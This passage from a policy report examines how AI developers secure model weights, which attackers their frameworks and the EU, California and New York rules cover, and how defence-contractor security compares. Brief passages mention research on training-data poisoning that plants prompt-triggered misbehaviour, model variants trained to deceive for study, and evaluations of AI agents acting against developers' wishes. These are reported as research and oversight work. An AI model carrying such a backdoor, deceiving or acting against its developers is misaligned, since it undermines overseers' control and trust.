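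Meta got its 75 percent score without saying which thieves it would stop. It did specify other measures, such as limiting access to a Critical model to a small number of experts. Scores on this criterion depend more on clarity than on strength, so a company that clearly promised to stop only amateurs could in principle score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present and could not judge their quality.

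The ranking is different on a criterion about the security controls themselves. Amazon came first with 74 percent because it gave nearly three pages of detail on measures such as encryption, although it doesn't distinguish among the outside attackers it would stop. OpenAI scored 40 percent and Meta 10 percent. xAI, which had named a "motivated non-state actor" as its attacker, scored zero because it gave no detail about how it would stop one.

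Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned outside checks that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25 percent for that. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers' growing abilities. A developer that has promised to stop criminals but doesn't track how they are improving could break that promise without noticing.

SaferAI had published an earlier round of scores in July 2025, using a more detailed method than before, which explains some of the changes in scores. Anthropic's score had fallen since October 2024, partly because of a footnote on insiders that the company changed days before it released its Claude 4 models. TIME reported that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called this "very bad process". TIME overstated the change by describing it as removing Anthropic's commitments on insider threats, since the policy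 still covered employees without access to systems that process weights.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME. Google DeepMind, whose score had also fallen, replied that reviews by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute didn't take all of its safety work into account.

### What the AI Safety Index could not grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. A panel of seven experts worked from public evidence gathered up to June 3 and from a survey that five of the companies answered. None of the indicators measures how well a company protects its model weights. The institute says it "cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights" because companies rarely disclose them.

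The institute looked instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. That is a poor substitute, since a company can test a model's hacking ability thoroughly and still leave its weights easy to steal.

The closest the Index comes to grading security is in its marks for safety frameworks, which follow SaferAI's indicators and treat control of access to models as one part of managing risk. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, have no published framework and received a D- or an F. (Z.ai is the company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.)

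The reviewers judged Google DeepMind's use of RAND's security levels to be sound, but graded the company below Anthropic and OpenAI because they also considered matters such as who can halt a release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI uses those levels to set its own obligations. The summaries the reviewers received covered attackers unevenly. The summary of Google's safeguards listed SL2+, SL3 and SL4, while the summary of xAI's listed filters and safety training but omitted its promise about non-state thieves.

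None of the Index's main recommendations to the nine companies concerns protecting model weights or naming the attackers to defend against. The closest is for Anthropic and Google to restore their earlier pledges to pause, which would matter if a company found that it couldn't protect a dangerous model. The reviewers also objected to policies that let a developer relax its safeguards when competitors have weaker ones.

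The survey asked companies how far they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind answered "fully", Anthropic and Meta "substantially", and OpenAI said that implementation was in progress. The institute could not verify these answers. Full implementation would not mean that Google DeepMind can stop a state attacker, because the company recommends SL4 only for models that can automate its AI research.

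The International AI Safety Report, a series written by independent experts with advisers from 30 countries, also relies on published evidence. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites the companies' own documents, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported stronger security for models that might help someone make biological weapons. It warns more generally that the effectiveness of current safeguards is often uncertain. The series does not endorse any particular policy.

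These reviews are less independent of one another than they seem. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on both the 2025 scores and the *Second Key Update*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also credits SaferAI and RAND among its reviewers. Agreement among these reviewers may therefore reflect a shared reading of the same documents.

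### Estimates of the security companies have reached

A few specialists have estimated where companies stand on RAND's scale. These estimates are informed guesses, since none of the specialists reports having tested a company's defences.

In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, gave an estimate based on her dealings with the companies (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the scorecard AI Lab Watch, gave one based on the companies' public statements in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, gives a third estimate and cites company documents and recent security lapses.

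| Source | Estimated level | Attackers the author thinks companies should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and approaching SL3; perhaps some SL4 work at the most advanced; some companies much lower | States' top-priority operations, within about three years |
| Stein-Perlman, 2025 | OpenAI slightly above SL2; Google DeepMind at SL2 | Criminal groups for models of that time; states for future ones |
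| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | Broadly SL3 | Leading state services, for riskier internal models |

Thiergart knows the companies better than most outsiders do, but she leads a project that aims to raise their security, so she has some interest in showing that it is too low.

Stein-Perlman found Google's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible, but he thought SL2 was too weak for its models because criminals could steal the weights and spread them. He thought xAI had promised enough, but that its security was very unlikely to stop a motivated non-state actor. OpenAI said it had reduced the risks sufficiently but did not say which attackers it could stop, so he had to guess. He thought Anthropic's promise to resist organised crime and corporate spies would be adequate if true, but he doubted it because the promise left out so many insiders.

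If the 2026 estimate is right, a leading intelligence service would have a good chance of succeeding against most developers with an ordinary operation. A policy that excludes state attackers would then at least describe the company's defences accurately.

Rating a company at a single level can also hide large differences among its controls. According to the 2026 essay, Anthropic already lets only approved programs run, which is one of the controls on RAND's SL4 list. Its limit on outgoing data is also a step toward SL4, but Anthropic enforces the limit through the network, while SL4 requires hardware. A thief would choose the weakest route, so having a few SL4 controls doesn't put a company at SL4.

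### Models that stay inside the company

The same author argues that companies' most dangerous internal models are no more secure than the companies as a whole, which are at roughly SL3. Some of these models are more capable than anything the company sells. Others are variants that researchers have trained to comply with every request, to behave deceptively for study, or to be as dangerous as possible to show the company the worst case. Some also have access to the systems that train new models.

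Frameworks usually require stronger security when tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A variant built for a small research project may never go through those tests, in which case it wouldn't trigger the requirement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further than most and requires extra safeguards for Critical models during development. But it might not cover a variant that is more dangerous than the public model and still below Critical.

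The author proposes that companies list all their internal models and automatically identify those that need a full risk assessment. Any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one would by default get stronger security, enough to withstand at least RAND's OC4 class of attackers. Companies would then defend a small group of models against leading state services years before they could extend the same protection to everything.

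The proposal makes most sense for a model more capable than any on the market, because a thief can't get those abilities elsewhere. It is less convincing for a model that differs from the public version only in lacking refusals, since anyone who steals the public version's weights can train the refusals away. Stealing the model without refusals would still save a thief some work, which matters more to a criminal group than to a state with its own AI researchers.

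An internal model can also be easier to protect, because it may run on fewer machines than one that serves millions of customers. That advantage shrinks once most of the staff use the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had deployed its latest flagship model broadly within the company before outside safety tests were finished.

### Known thefts and signs of state interest

Whether these policies cover the right attackers depends partly on who has tried to steal from AI developers. None of the incidents that reviewers cite is a known case of a state stealing a leading closed model's weights.

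A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. Thiergart cites a Chinese engineer at Google who left in 2024 with more than 500 documents about chip design. He took no weights, and his nationality doesn't show that a government sent him. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company launched a limited release. The group reportedly gained the use of the model, which is different from copying it. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed both information about Mythos Preview and the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

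These incidents are better evidence for covering insiders and contractors than for covering states. The Google case shows that an engineer with legitimate access can steal valuable secrets, and Anthropic excluded this kind of attacker from ASL-3 in May 2025.

No state is publicly known to have stolen a model, but this is only weak evidence that none has, since RAND's experts knew of many state operations that never became public. If states had stolen three models and each theft had a 10 percent chance of becoming known, there would be a 73 percent chance (0.9³) that the public knew of none. A theft by a criminal who sold or published the weights would be much harder to keep quiet, so public cases probably overstate the share of attacks by non-state groups.

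Other evidence of state interest in stealing model weights is indirect, such as the Commerce Department's order restricting access to Anthropic's models and the misuse of Claude by state-sponsored groups. The Future of Life Institute notes American allegations that leading Chinese developers have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. If the allegations are true, a model stolen by a rival company could reach a military. This evidence makes state interest plausible, but a government's fear of theft is weaker evidence than an attempted theft would be.

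### The case against the reviewers

Companies can object that these ratings measure how much they publish. A developer that keeps its defences secret for good reason scores lower than one that describes its encryption at length. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20, while other raters put Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues answer that they chose practices a company should document publicly, and that without audits outsiders can't tell whether a secretive company has strong or weak security. That is a fair reason to lower a company's score for accountability, but a low score doesn't show that a thief could break in.

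The comparison with nuclear power and aviation may also be too demanding. Those industries developed their practices over decades, and Stelling and colleagues call their own standard aspirational. But they calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on each criterion would score 51 percent, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

A more serious objection is that reviewers overrate what a thief would gain. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that openly available models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If so, a state that stole a closed model would gain at most about a year over waiting for an open one. A year's head start on help with known weapons or ordinary hacking may not justify the cost of defending against states.

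The objection is weaker for models that speed up AI research, and it concerns only theft. Thiergart argues that when two countries are almost level, each has more reason to sabotage the other, because a setback of a few weeks could decide which of them automates AI research first. Sabotage can also take little effort. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. If Thiergart is right, tampering becomes more valuable as a lead shrinks, while theft becomes less valuable, so a policy limited to stolen weights would not cover the larger danger.

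Even some critics have accepted that companies need not defend against state attackers for a time. In 2025, Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was appropriate for the models then in use, although he thought only SL5 would give real assurance. He opposed a safety-focused company adopting SL5 on its own, partly because less careful rivals would put it under pressure to move quickly. But he considered SL5 necessary once models could greatly accelerate AI research, because a developer whose model could be stolen immediately would have little room to put safety first. His judgement about 2025 models therefore does little to justify SL3 for the much more capable models of late 2026.

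### What evaluators inside the companies may examine

Evaluators with access to a company's staff and systems could find out whether its security works. So far, their published work has mostly covered the models rather than company security. OpenAI, for example, says outside teams tested GPT-5 for skills such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. It told the Future of Life Institute that such testers need its approval to publish results from testing done before a model's release.

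METR has had deeper access. To review part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The part it reviewed covered the danger of a model automating research, not the danger from thieves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

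In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

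Under these terms, an evaluator could publish a finding about weight security if its review covered the subject. But all four organisations are known mainly for studying how AI models behave or work internally, and testing whether a spy could get into a data centre takes different skills. Employee-like access would help more with simpler questions, such as how many people can access the weights and how often the company makes exceptions to its own rules.

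An evaluator could publish a useful finding about a company's security without describing any of its controls. For example, it could report that ten professional hackers with $1 million had spent three months trying to reach the weights and failed. Outsiders would then know whether the company could resist an OC3 attack. If the hackers had succeeded, the company would have good reason to ask for a delay in publication while it fixed the weakness.

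## Attackers covered by laws now in force

Evaluators such as METR can examine a developer's security only on terms the developer accepts, but the law leaves developers less choice. The European Union requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and a developer that follows the EU's official guidance must tell a regulator which attackers it plans to stop. California requires large developers to describe publicly how they protect their model weights. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws sets a common standard for how capable an attacker developers must be able to resist.

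### The EU's duty of adequate cybersecurity

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for such a model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate" or name any attackers.

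The Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, explains how developers can meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Samwald and colleagues, who led the drafting, say that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even for signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard that may shape what other governments expect of developers.

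In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still provide adequate cybersecurity for its models, but it doesn't have to prove this by naming the attackers it can stop.

### The Security Goal

A signatory must define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". When setting the goal, the signatory must consider at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

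Taken literally, "non-state external threats" covers every criminal gang, hacktivist and corporate spy. The phrase has no exception like the one Anthropic made for about ten groups with state-level resources. But the Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded these attackers may be, so a developer could argue that it only has to plan for those with ordinary skills and funding.

States are covered only if they count as "other expected threat actors". This phrase could mean the attackers a developer actually expects or those it ought to expect. Under the first reading, a company could avoid the duty by not looking into who wants its models. The requirement to consider a model's capabilities suggests the second reading, because what a model can do largely determines who will want to steal it.

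A developer that has publicly warned about hostile states would find it hard to leave them out of its security goal. Anthropic has warned about authoritarian states and state-sponsored misuse of Claude. Those warnings don't show that a state is trying to steal the model's weights, but a regulator could reasonably ask why the company didn't expect one to try. Anthropic could still include only some state attacks in its goal, as it did in its ASL-3 list.

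The Code also limits how low a developer can set its security goal. Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks, including those from theft, are acceptable. If a state could cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, a goal of stopping only criminals might leave too much risk. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but the Code requires them to justify the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

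### How the drafts treated RAND's levels

The drafts of the Code were more specific about the strength of the attackers. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a level of security because commenters on the first draft wanted more concrete measures. The drafters expected further comments on whether the level was right. They kept the level in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) but removed it from the final text.

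| Text | Attackers the developer must plan for | Minimum level | Treatment of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | RAND's SL3 benchmark | Developers that expect state theft are encouraged to adopt and research SL4 or above |
| Third draft (March 2025) | Well-resourced, motivated non-state attackers, including human and AI insiders | RAND's SL3 goal "or equivalent" | Developers commit to reach higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as separate measures specify |
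| Final Code (July 2025) | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | None | Included if expected |

The change from an SL3 "benchmark" to an SL3 "goal" already gave developers more freedom, because they could use controls other than RAND's if those controls stopped the same attackers.

The final Code mentions RAND's 2024 report only as an example of guidance. A developer must tell the AI Office how far its security measures align with international standards or such guidance. It could report poor alignment and still meet its own Security Goal.

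The final text is stricter than the second draft in one respect, because signatories must now include the state attackers they expect in their goal, rather than only being encouraged to prepare for them. But they no longer have to reach SL3 against anyone, so a weak defence against criminals is easier to justify. Industry lobbyists had complained that the draft security rules were too prescriptive and should depend more on risk, which may partly explain the change.

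The drafts also covered "associated assets" such as unreleased algorithmic insights. The final security commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure but doesn't mention research secrets. A spy could therefore do serious damage by memorising a new training technique, which the commitment doesn't expressly protect.

### Exceptions and substitutes

The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. There is little reason to guard a model closely when a thief could download a better one. The exemption could cover a developer's older models fairly soon, as open models catch up. However, a model can be less capable than an open one overall and still be better at a particular dangerous task, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare two such models.

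For models that remain covered, the Code lists security objectives and controls that would meet them. For example, developers must prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage, and the listed control is strong encryption with the keys stored in a dedicated chip. A developer may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. It may also introduce controls in stages as a model becomes more capable.

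Some of the listed controls would help against states as well as criminals. They include confidential computing, which RAND placed at SL4, though the Code requires it only "as appropriate". The Code also has measures for vetting staff and isolating models. A developer with a modest Security Goal may therefore have to adopt fairly demanding controls, or equally good substitutes.

### What European regulators can see and do

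The AI Office can see much more than the reviewers who score published policies. By the time a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must give the office a Model Report that describes the Security Goal, every security measure in place and how these measures meet that goal. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. A signatory acting in good faith can submit a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to deliver the full one. Signatories must generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

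The public may not see the Security Goal, because developers can send the report through a secure channel. OpenAI's public summary of its framework, for example, doesn't include the company's full goal. Google's published security levels suggest its goal, but Google may have given the AI Office a different one. Secrecy has some benefit, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from a published list of excluded attackers which companies hadn't prepared for it.

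Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, get access to a model and order its recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A recall does little about weights that a thief has already copied. These powers are more useful before a theft, when the Commission could ask a developer why its Security Goal omits state attackers and whether its defences match the goal.

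### What California requires

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework".

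According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including securing unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

"Internal or external parties" covers everyone from a single employee to a foreign army, but doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company must be able to stop. The company has to describe its practices, and it complies even if those practices would stop only the least capable attackers. It doesn't have to identify which attackers it can and can't stop. It may redact details to protect its cybersecurity if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

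The law has more force because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the fine alone would rarely persuade a company to spend tens of millions of dollars on better security. A court ruling that the company had broken its safety promises might hurt it more than the fine.

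SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. An engineer who discovers that colleagues routinely skip the second approval for access to weights could report this safely if the company's framework promises that approval. Otherwise, the engineer would have no breach of the framework to report and would have to show that the company's conduct poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Greenblatt had raised the same problem with Anthropic's policy on insiders.

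SB 53 allows a company to weaken its promises, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. A company could therefore narrow its coverage of insiders just before releasing a model, as Anthropic did in May 2025, and explain the change three weeks later.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out an obvious use of a stolen model. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and its officers directed the model's attack on a power grid, the attack would probably not fit this part of the definition, however much damage it did. A model's help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction counts whether or not humans are in charge.

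### Anthropic's legal framework and its voluntary policy

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar rules, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate and voluntary. This lets the company recommend security against top-tier state attackers in that policy without taking on a legal duty to provide it. OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework.

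Suppose a developer promises in its voluntary policy to stop organised criminals, but the framework it publishes to comply with California's law describes only encryption and access controls. If a gang gets past those controls and steals the weights, the developer has broken its voluntary promise but may have followed its legal framework exactly. California's attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, because the law defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The developer would reply that the law applies only to the document it published to comply, which seems the more natural reading.

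Voluntary policies still carry some legal risk. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could be fined for writing in its voluntary policy that criminals were unlikely to steal its weights if its own tests showed the opposite. A promise to improve security next year would be harder to call false.

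A company can also use one document for several laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on SB 53. A company that published a document like this, including its Security Goal, would probably have to honour that goal in California too, although California law doesn't require one.

### New York's first text and its replacement

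New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) came closer to setting a level of attacker. It required a developer to describe reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors", but didn't define that phrase. A plan that could stop only amateurs would not have satisfied the law. A leading intelligence service is surely sophisticated, but so is a capable criminal gang, and a developer could have argued that planning for the gang was enough.

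The amended text, from the New York State Senate (2026), is less specific about attackers than the original. It uses California's wording about "internal or external parties" and doesn't mention sophisticated actors. Hochul had objected that the original dealt with large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

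| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Includes "sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" | "Internal or external parties" |
| Duty on security | Describe reasonable protections that appropriately reduce risk | Describe practices "in detail" and follow them | Describe practices and follow them |
| Limit on risk | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
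| When a theft of weights must be reported | If it shows an increased risk of critical harm | If it results in death or injury | If it results in death or injury |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes the $3 million fine for repeat violations as an increase. The fine is higher than California's maximum but a tenth of the amount in the original text of New York's bill.

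New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" improves on California's law. A developer that wrote only that it used industry-standard security would probably violate New York's law but might not violate California's. But a detailed description of controls doesn't necessarily reveal which attackers they can stop, as Amazon's framework showed.

New York could still add to these duties. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, which could plausibly include making developers name the attackers they plan for. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. However, the office's power over disclosure would be a weak basis for requiring every developer to reach SL4.

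### Why lawmakers let companies write their own promises

The three laws rely heavily on what companies write. In the EU, a signatory names the attackers it will resist and must then show that its defences match those attackers. In California and New York, a company describes its practices and must then follow them.

One reason for this design is that lawmakers would struggle to choose a better standard. Even RAND's experts disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. A list of controls fixed by statute in 2025 might already be out of date, while a company can revise its framework as attackers improve. California's legislators were also building on what companies already did. They noted that the major developers had published frameworks voluntarily but that some gave too little information, so they made publication compulsory. Many signatories of the White House commitments had disclosed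 little about how they protected their weights, but SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to address the subject.

The main objection is that companies can choose to defend against only weak attackers. A company that promises less has less to violate, so the law may discourage ambitious promises. In California, for example, a developer that promised to install every control on RAND's SL4 list but left one out would have broken its framework and could be fined. A developer that promised only passwords and staff training, and provided both, would have complied, although its weights would be far easier to steal.

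The small American fines make this problem less serious in one way, since few companies would abandon a security programme over a possible $1 million penalty. But they might leave the programme out of the legal document, and the public could then no longer hold them to it. The EU's Code handles the problem better because signatories must include non-state attackers, insiders and any others they expect, and must keep the risk of theft acceptable. However, outsiders may never learn what a signatory told the AI Office.

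A modest improvement would be to combine the two approaches by requiring companies to name the attackers they plan for and publish the list. Lawmakers wouldn't have to decide how much security is enough. The public could see if a company had planned only for weak attackers, and a company with good reasons for leaving out state attackers could explain them.

### A developer that openly excludes states

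Suppose a large developer publishes a framework saying that its security should stop criminals, corporate spies and insiders, but not states that target it. The developer follows the framework exactly, and its best model is well ahead of any open model.

| Rule | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful if it should expect a state to want the model; probably yes otherwise |
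| EU AI Act, for a developer that hasn't signed the Code | Depends on whether its security is "adequate" |
| California's SB 53 | Yes |
| New York's amended RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if it describes its practices in enough detail |
| New York's original RAISE Act | Probably not, if theft by a state posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

In the EU, whether a developer must plan for theft by a state would depend on the model and on what the developer knew. If the model mainly wrote better advertising copy, the developer could plausibly say that it didn't expect a state to steal it. If the model could find unknown flaws in most widely used software, that claim would be hard to believe. The developer could still argue that stopping a leading intelligence service was impossible, but that concerns whether its security is adequate, not whether a state is likely to attack.

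In California, disclosing the exclusion protects the developer from accusations that it misled the public about its defences. If a state then stole the weights and quietly kept them, the developer wouldn't have broken its framework. It also wouldn't have to report the theft to California unless someone died or was injured as a result. A developer that had signed the EU's Code would at least have to update its Model Report for the AI Office, because a known theft would undermine its claim that the risk was acceptable.

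## How defence contractors and nuclear plants are told which attackers to resist

AI developers largely decide for themselves which attackers to plan for, even under the new laws. The US government decides more of this for defence contractors and nuclear plants. It tells contractors which security controls to install, including some designed to resist state hackers. It tells nuclear plants which attackers they must be able to defeat, but excuses them from defending against enemy governments.

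### From contract clause to certification

A company that makes missile parts may hold unclassified drawings that would help a foreign military. The US government calls such material controlled unclassified information, or CUI. A standard clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies to protect it and to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. Since the end of 2017, they have had to follow SP 800-171, a list of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

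The version in force has 110 requirements, such as multifactor authentication and prompt repair of software flaws, but it doesn't specify which attackers these should stop. NIST's supplement, SP 800-172, specifies advanced persistent threats and adds controls for the critical programmes and other valuable targets they are likely to attack. NIST assumed that such attackers would sometimes get in, so many of the controls are meant to find them and limit the damage. For example, a company may have to staff a security centre around the clock and search its network for hidden intruders. These controls bind a company only if its contract includes them.

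The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to check that contractors did what they had agreed to do. The table shows the programme as the department planned it.

| Level | Information the company holds | Required controls | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic controls | The company, every year |
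| 2 | CUI | All 110 in SP 800-171 | An accredited outside assessor every three years; for some contracts, the company itself |
| 3 | CUI in the most critical programmes | Those 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years |

Only Level 3 is aimed at advanced persistent threats. The department estimated in 2024 that about 1,500 of some 220,000 companies would need it. Level 3 adds 24 controls, but they don't include two-person authorisation of critical operations. That control is in SP 800-172, and Anthropic already requires it for access to its model weights.

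A contractor's required level depends on the information it holds, not on which attackers it expects. A twelve-person machine shop that stores controlled drawings of a submarine valve needs Level 2, even if it thinks foreign spies are unaware of it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, an AI developer must work out which attackers to expect beyond a required minimum.

However, these rules require contractors to install security controls, not to succeed in stopping attackers. A contractor that installs all 110 controls may have complied fully even if Chinese intelligence still steals its drawings.

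The first phase began on November 10, 2025, when the department started requiring self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 in contracts. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow a year later and Level 3 a year after that, and the whole programme was to be in force by November 2028. The department suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026, as the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced.

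### Clearances for classified work

Companies that handle classified information must follow the stricter rules of the National Industrial Security Program. A company needs a facility clearance, which it can get only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it. Officials check whether foreigners own or influence the company, and its senior managers need clearances of their own. The company must also run a programme to detect insider threats.

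Employees need personnel clearances. The government investigates their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and keeps checking after clearing them. The government therefore shares the work of resisting foreign spies with the company, which guards the information.

The rules get stricter as the damage that disclosure could do increases, from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret. A company that breaks them can lose the clearance it needs for classified work, and a person who deliberately mishandles secrets can go to prison. One security manager told RAND researchers that these detailed rules were easier to follow than vaguer ones because they left little room for doubt.

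Clearances don't stop every insider. Edward Snowden, who took a large number of secret documents from the National Security Agency in 2013, worked for a contractor and held a Top Secret clearance.

### The contractors' record

For years, the department let contractors vouch for their own compliance with SP 800-171. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that they hadn't consistently installed the required controls, according to the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). Some lacked multifactor authentication, and others managed software flaws poorly. The department responded by planning the outside assessments that it has now suspended.

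States have continued to steal from contractors. In early 2018, weeks after the deadline for adopting SP 800-171, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes from a Navy contractor, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile, according to American officials. In 2022, US security agencies warned that Russian state hackers had targeted cleared contractors for at least two years and obtained sensitive unclassified information. Their methods included phishing, guessing passwords and exploiting known flaws.

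Those are ordinary methods, and SP 800-171 has controls against all of them. Better compliance would probably have stopped some of the Russian attacks, even though the list wasn't designed specifically to stop states. But public accounts of these thefts don't establish whether the victims had the controls in place, so they are weak evidence about how well the controls work.

The department suspended the second phase mainly because of its cost to small companies. According to GovCon Wire, the head of the Small Business Administration said that the programme affected more than 100,000 small businesses and that compliance could cost nearly $600,000. That figure is a maximum, and the agency's job is to represent small businesses.

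Assessors were also scarce. In May 2026, experts thought the programme needed thousands of them but had only around 100 (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). The department estimated in 2024 that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment every three years. To meet that demand, 100 assessors would each have had to complete more than 250 assessments a year.

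A companion memo told officials to remove Level 2 outside assessments and all Level 3 requirements from new solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next convenient point, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). So the department no longer requires companies to adopt the enhanced controls, the only set aimed at advanced persistent threats, unless a contract imposes them separately.

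The 110 basic requirements remain in force. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), the department is relying on self-assessments and its own evaluations during the pause. A contractor that lies about its security can also face a fraud case. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without meeting them. These cases deter false claims, but prosecutors can't examine tens of thousands of self-assessments.

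*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys that suggest why outside checks matter. Both came from firms that sell compliance products or services and so gain from contractors' worries, but the 2019 audit found much the same gap between confidence and proof.

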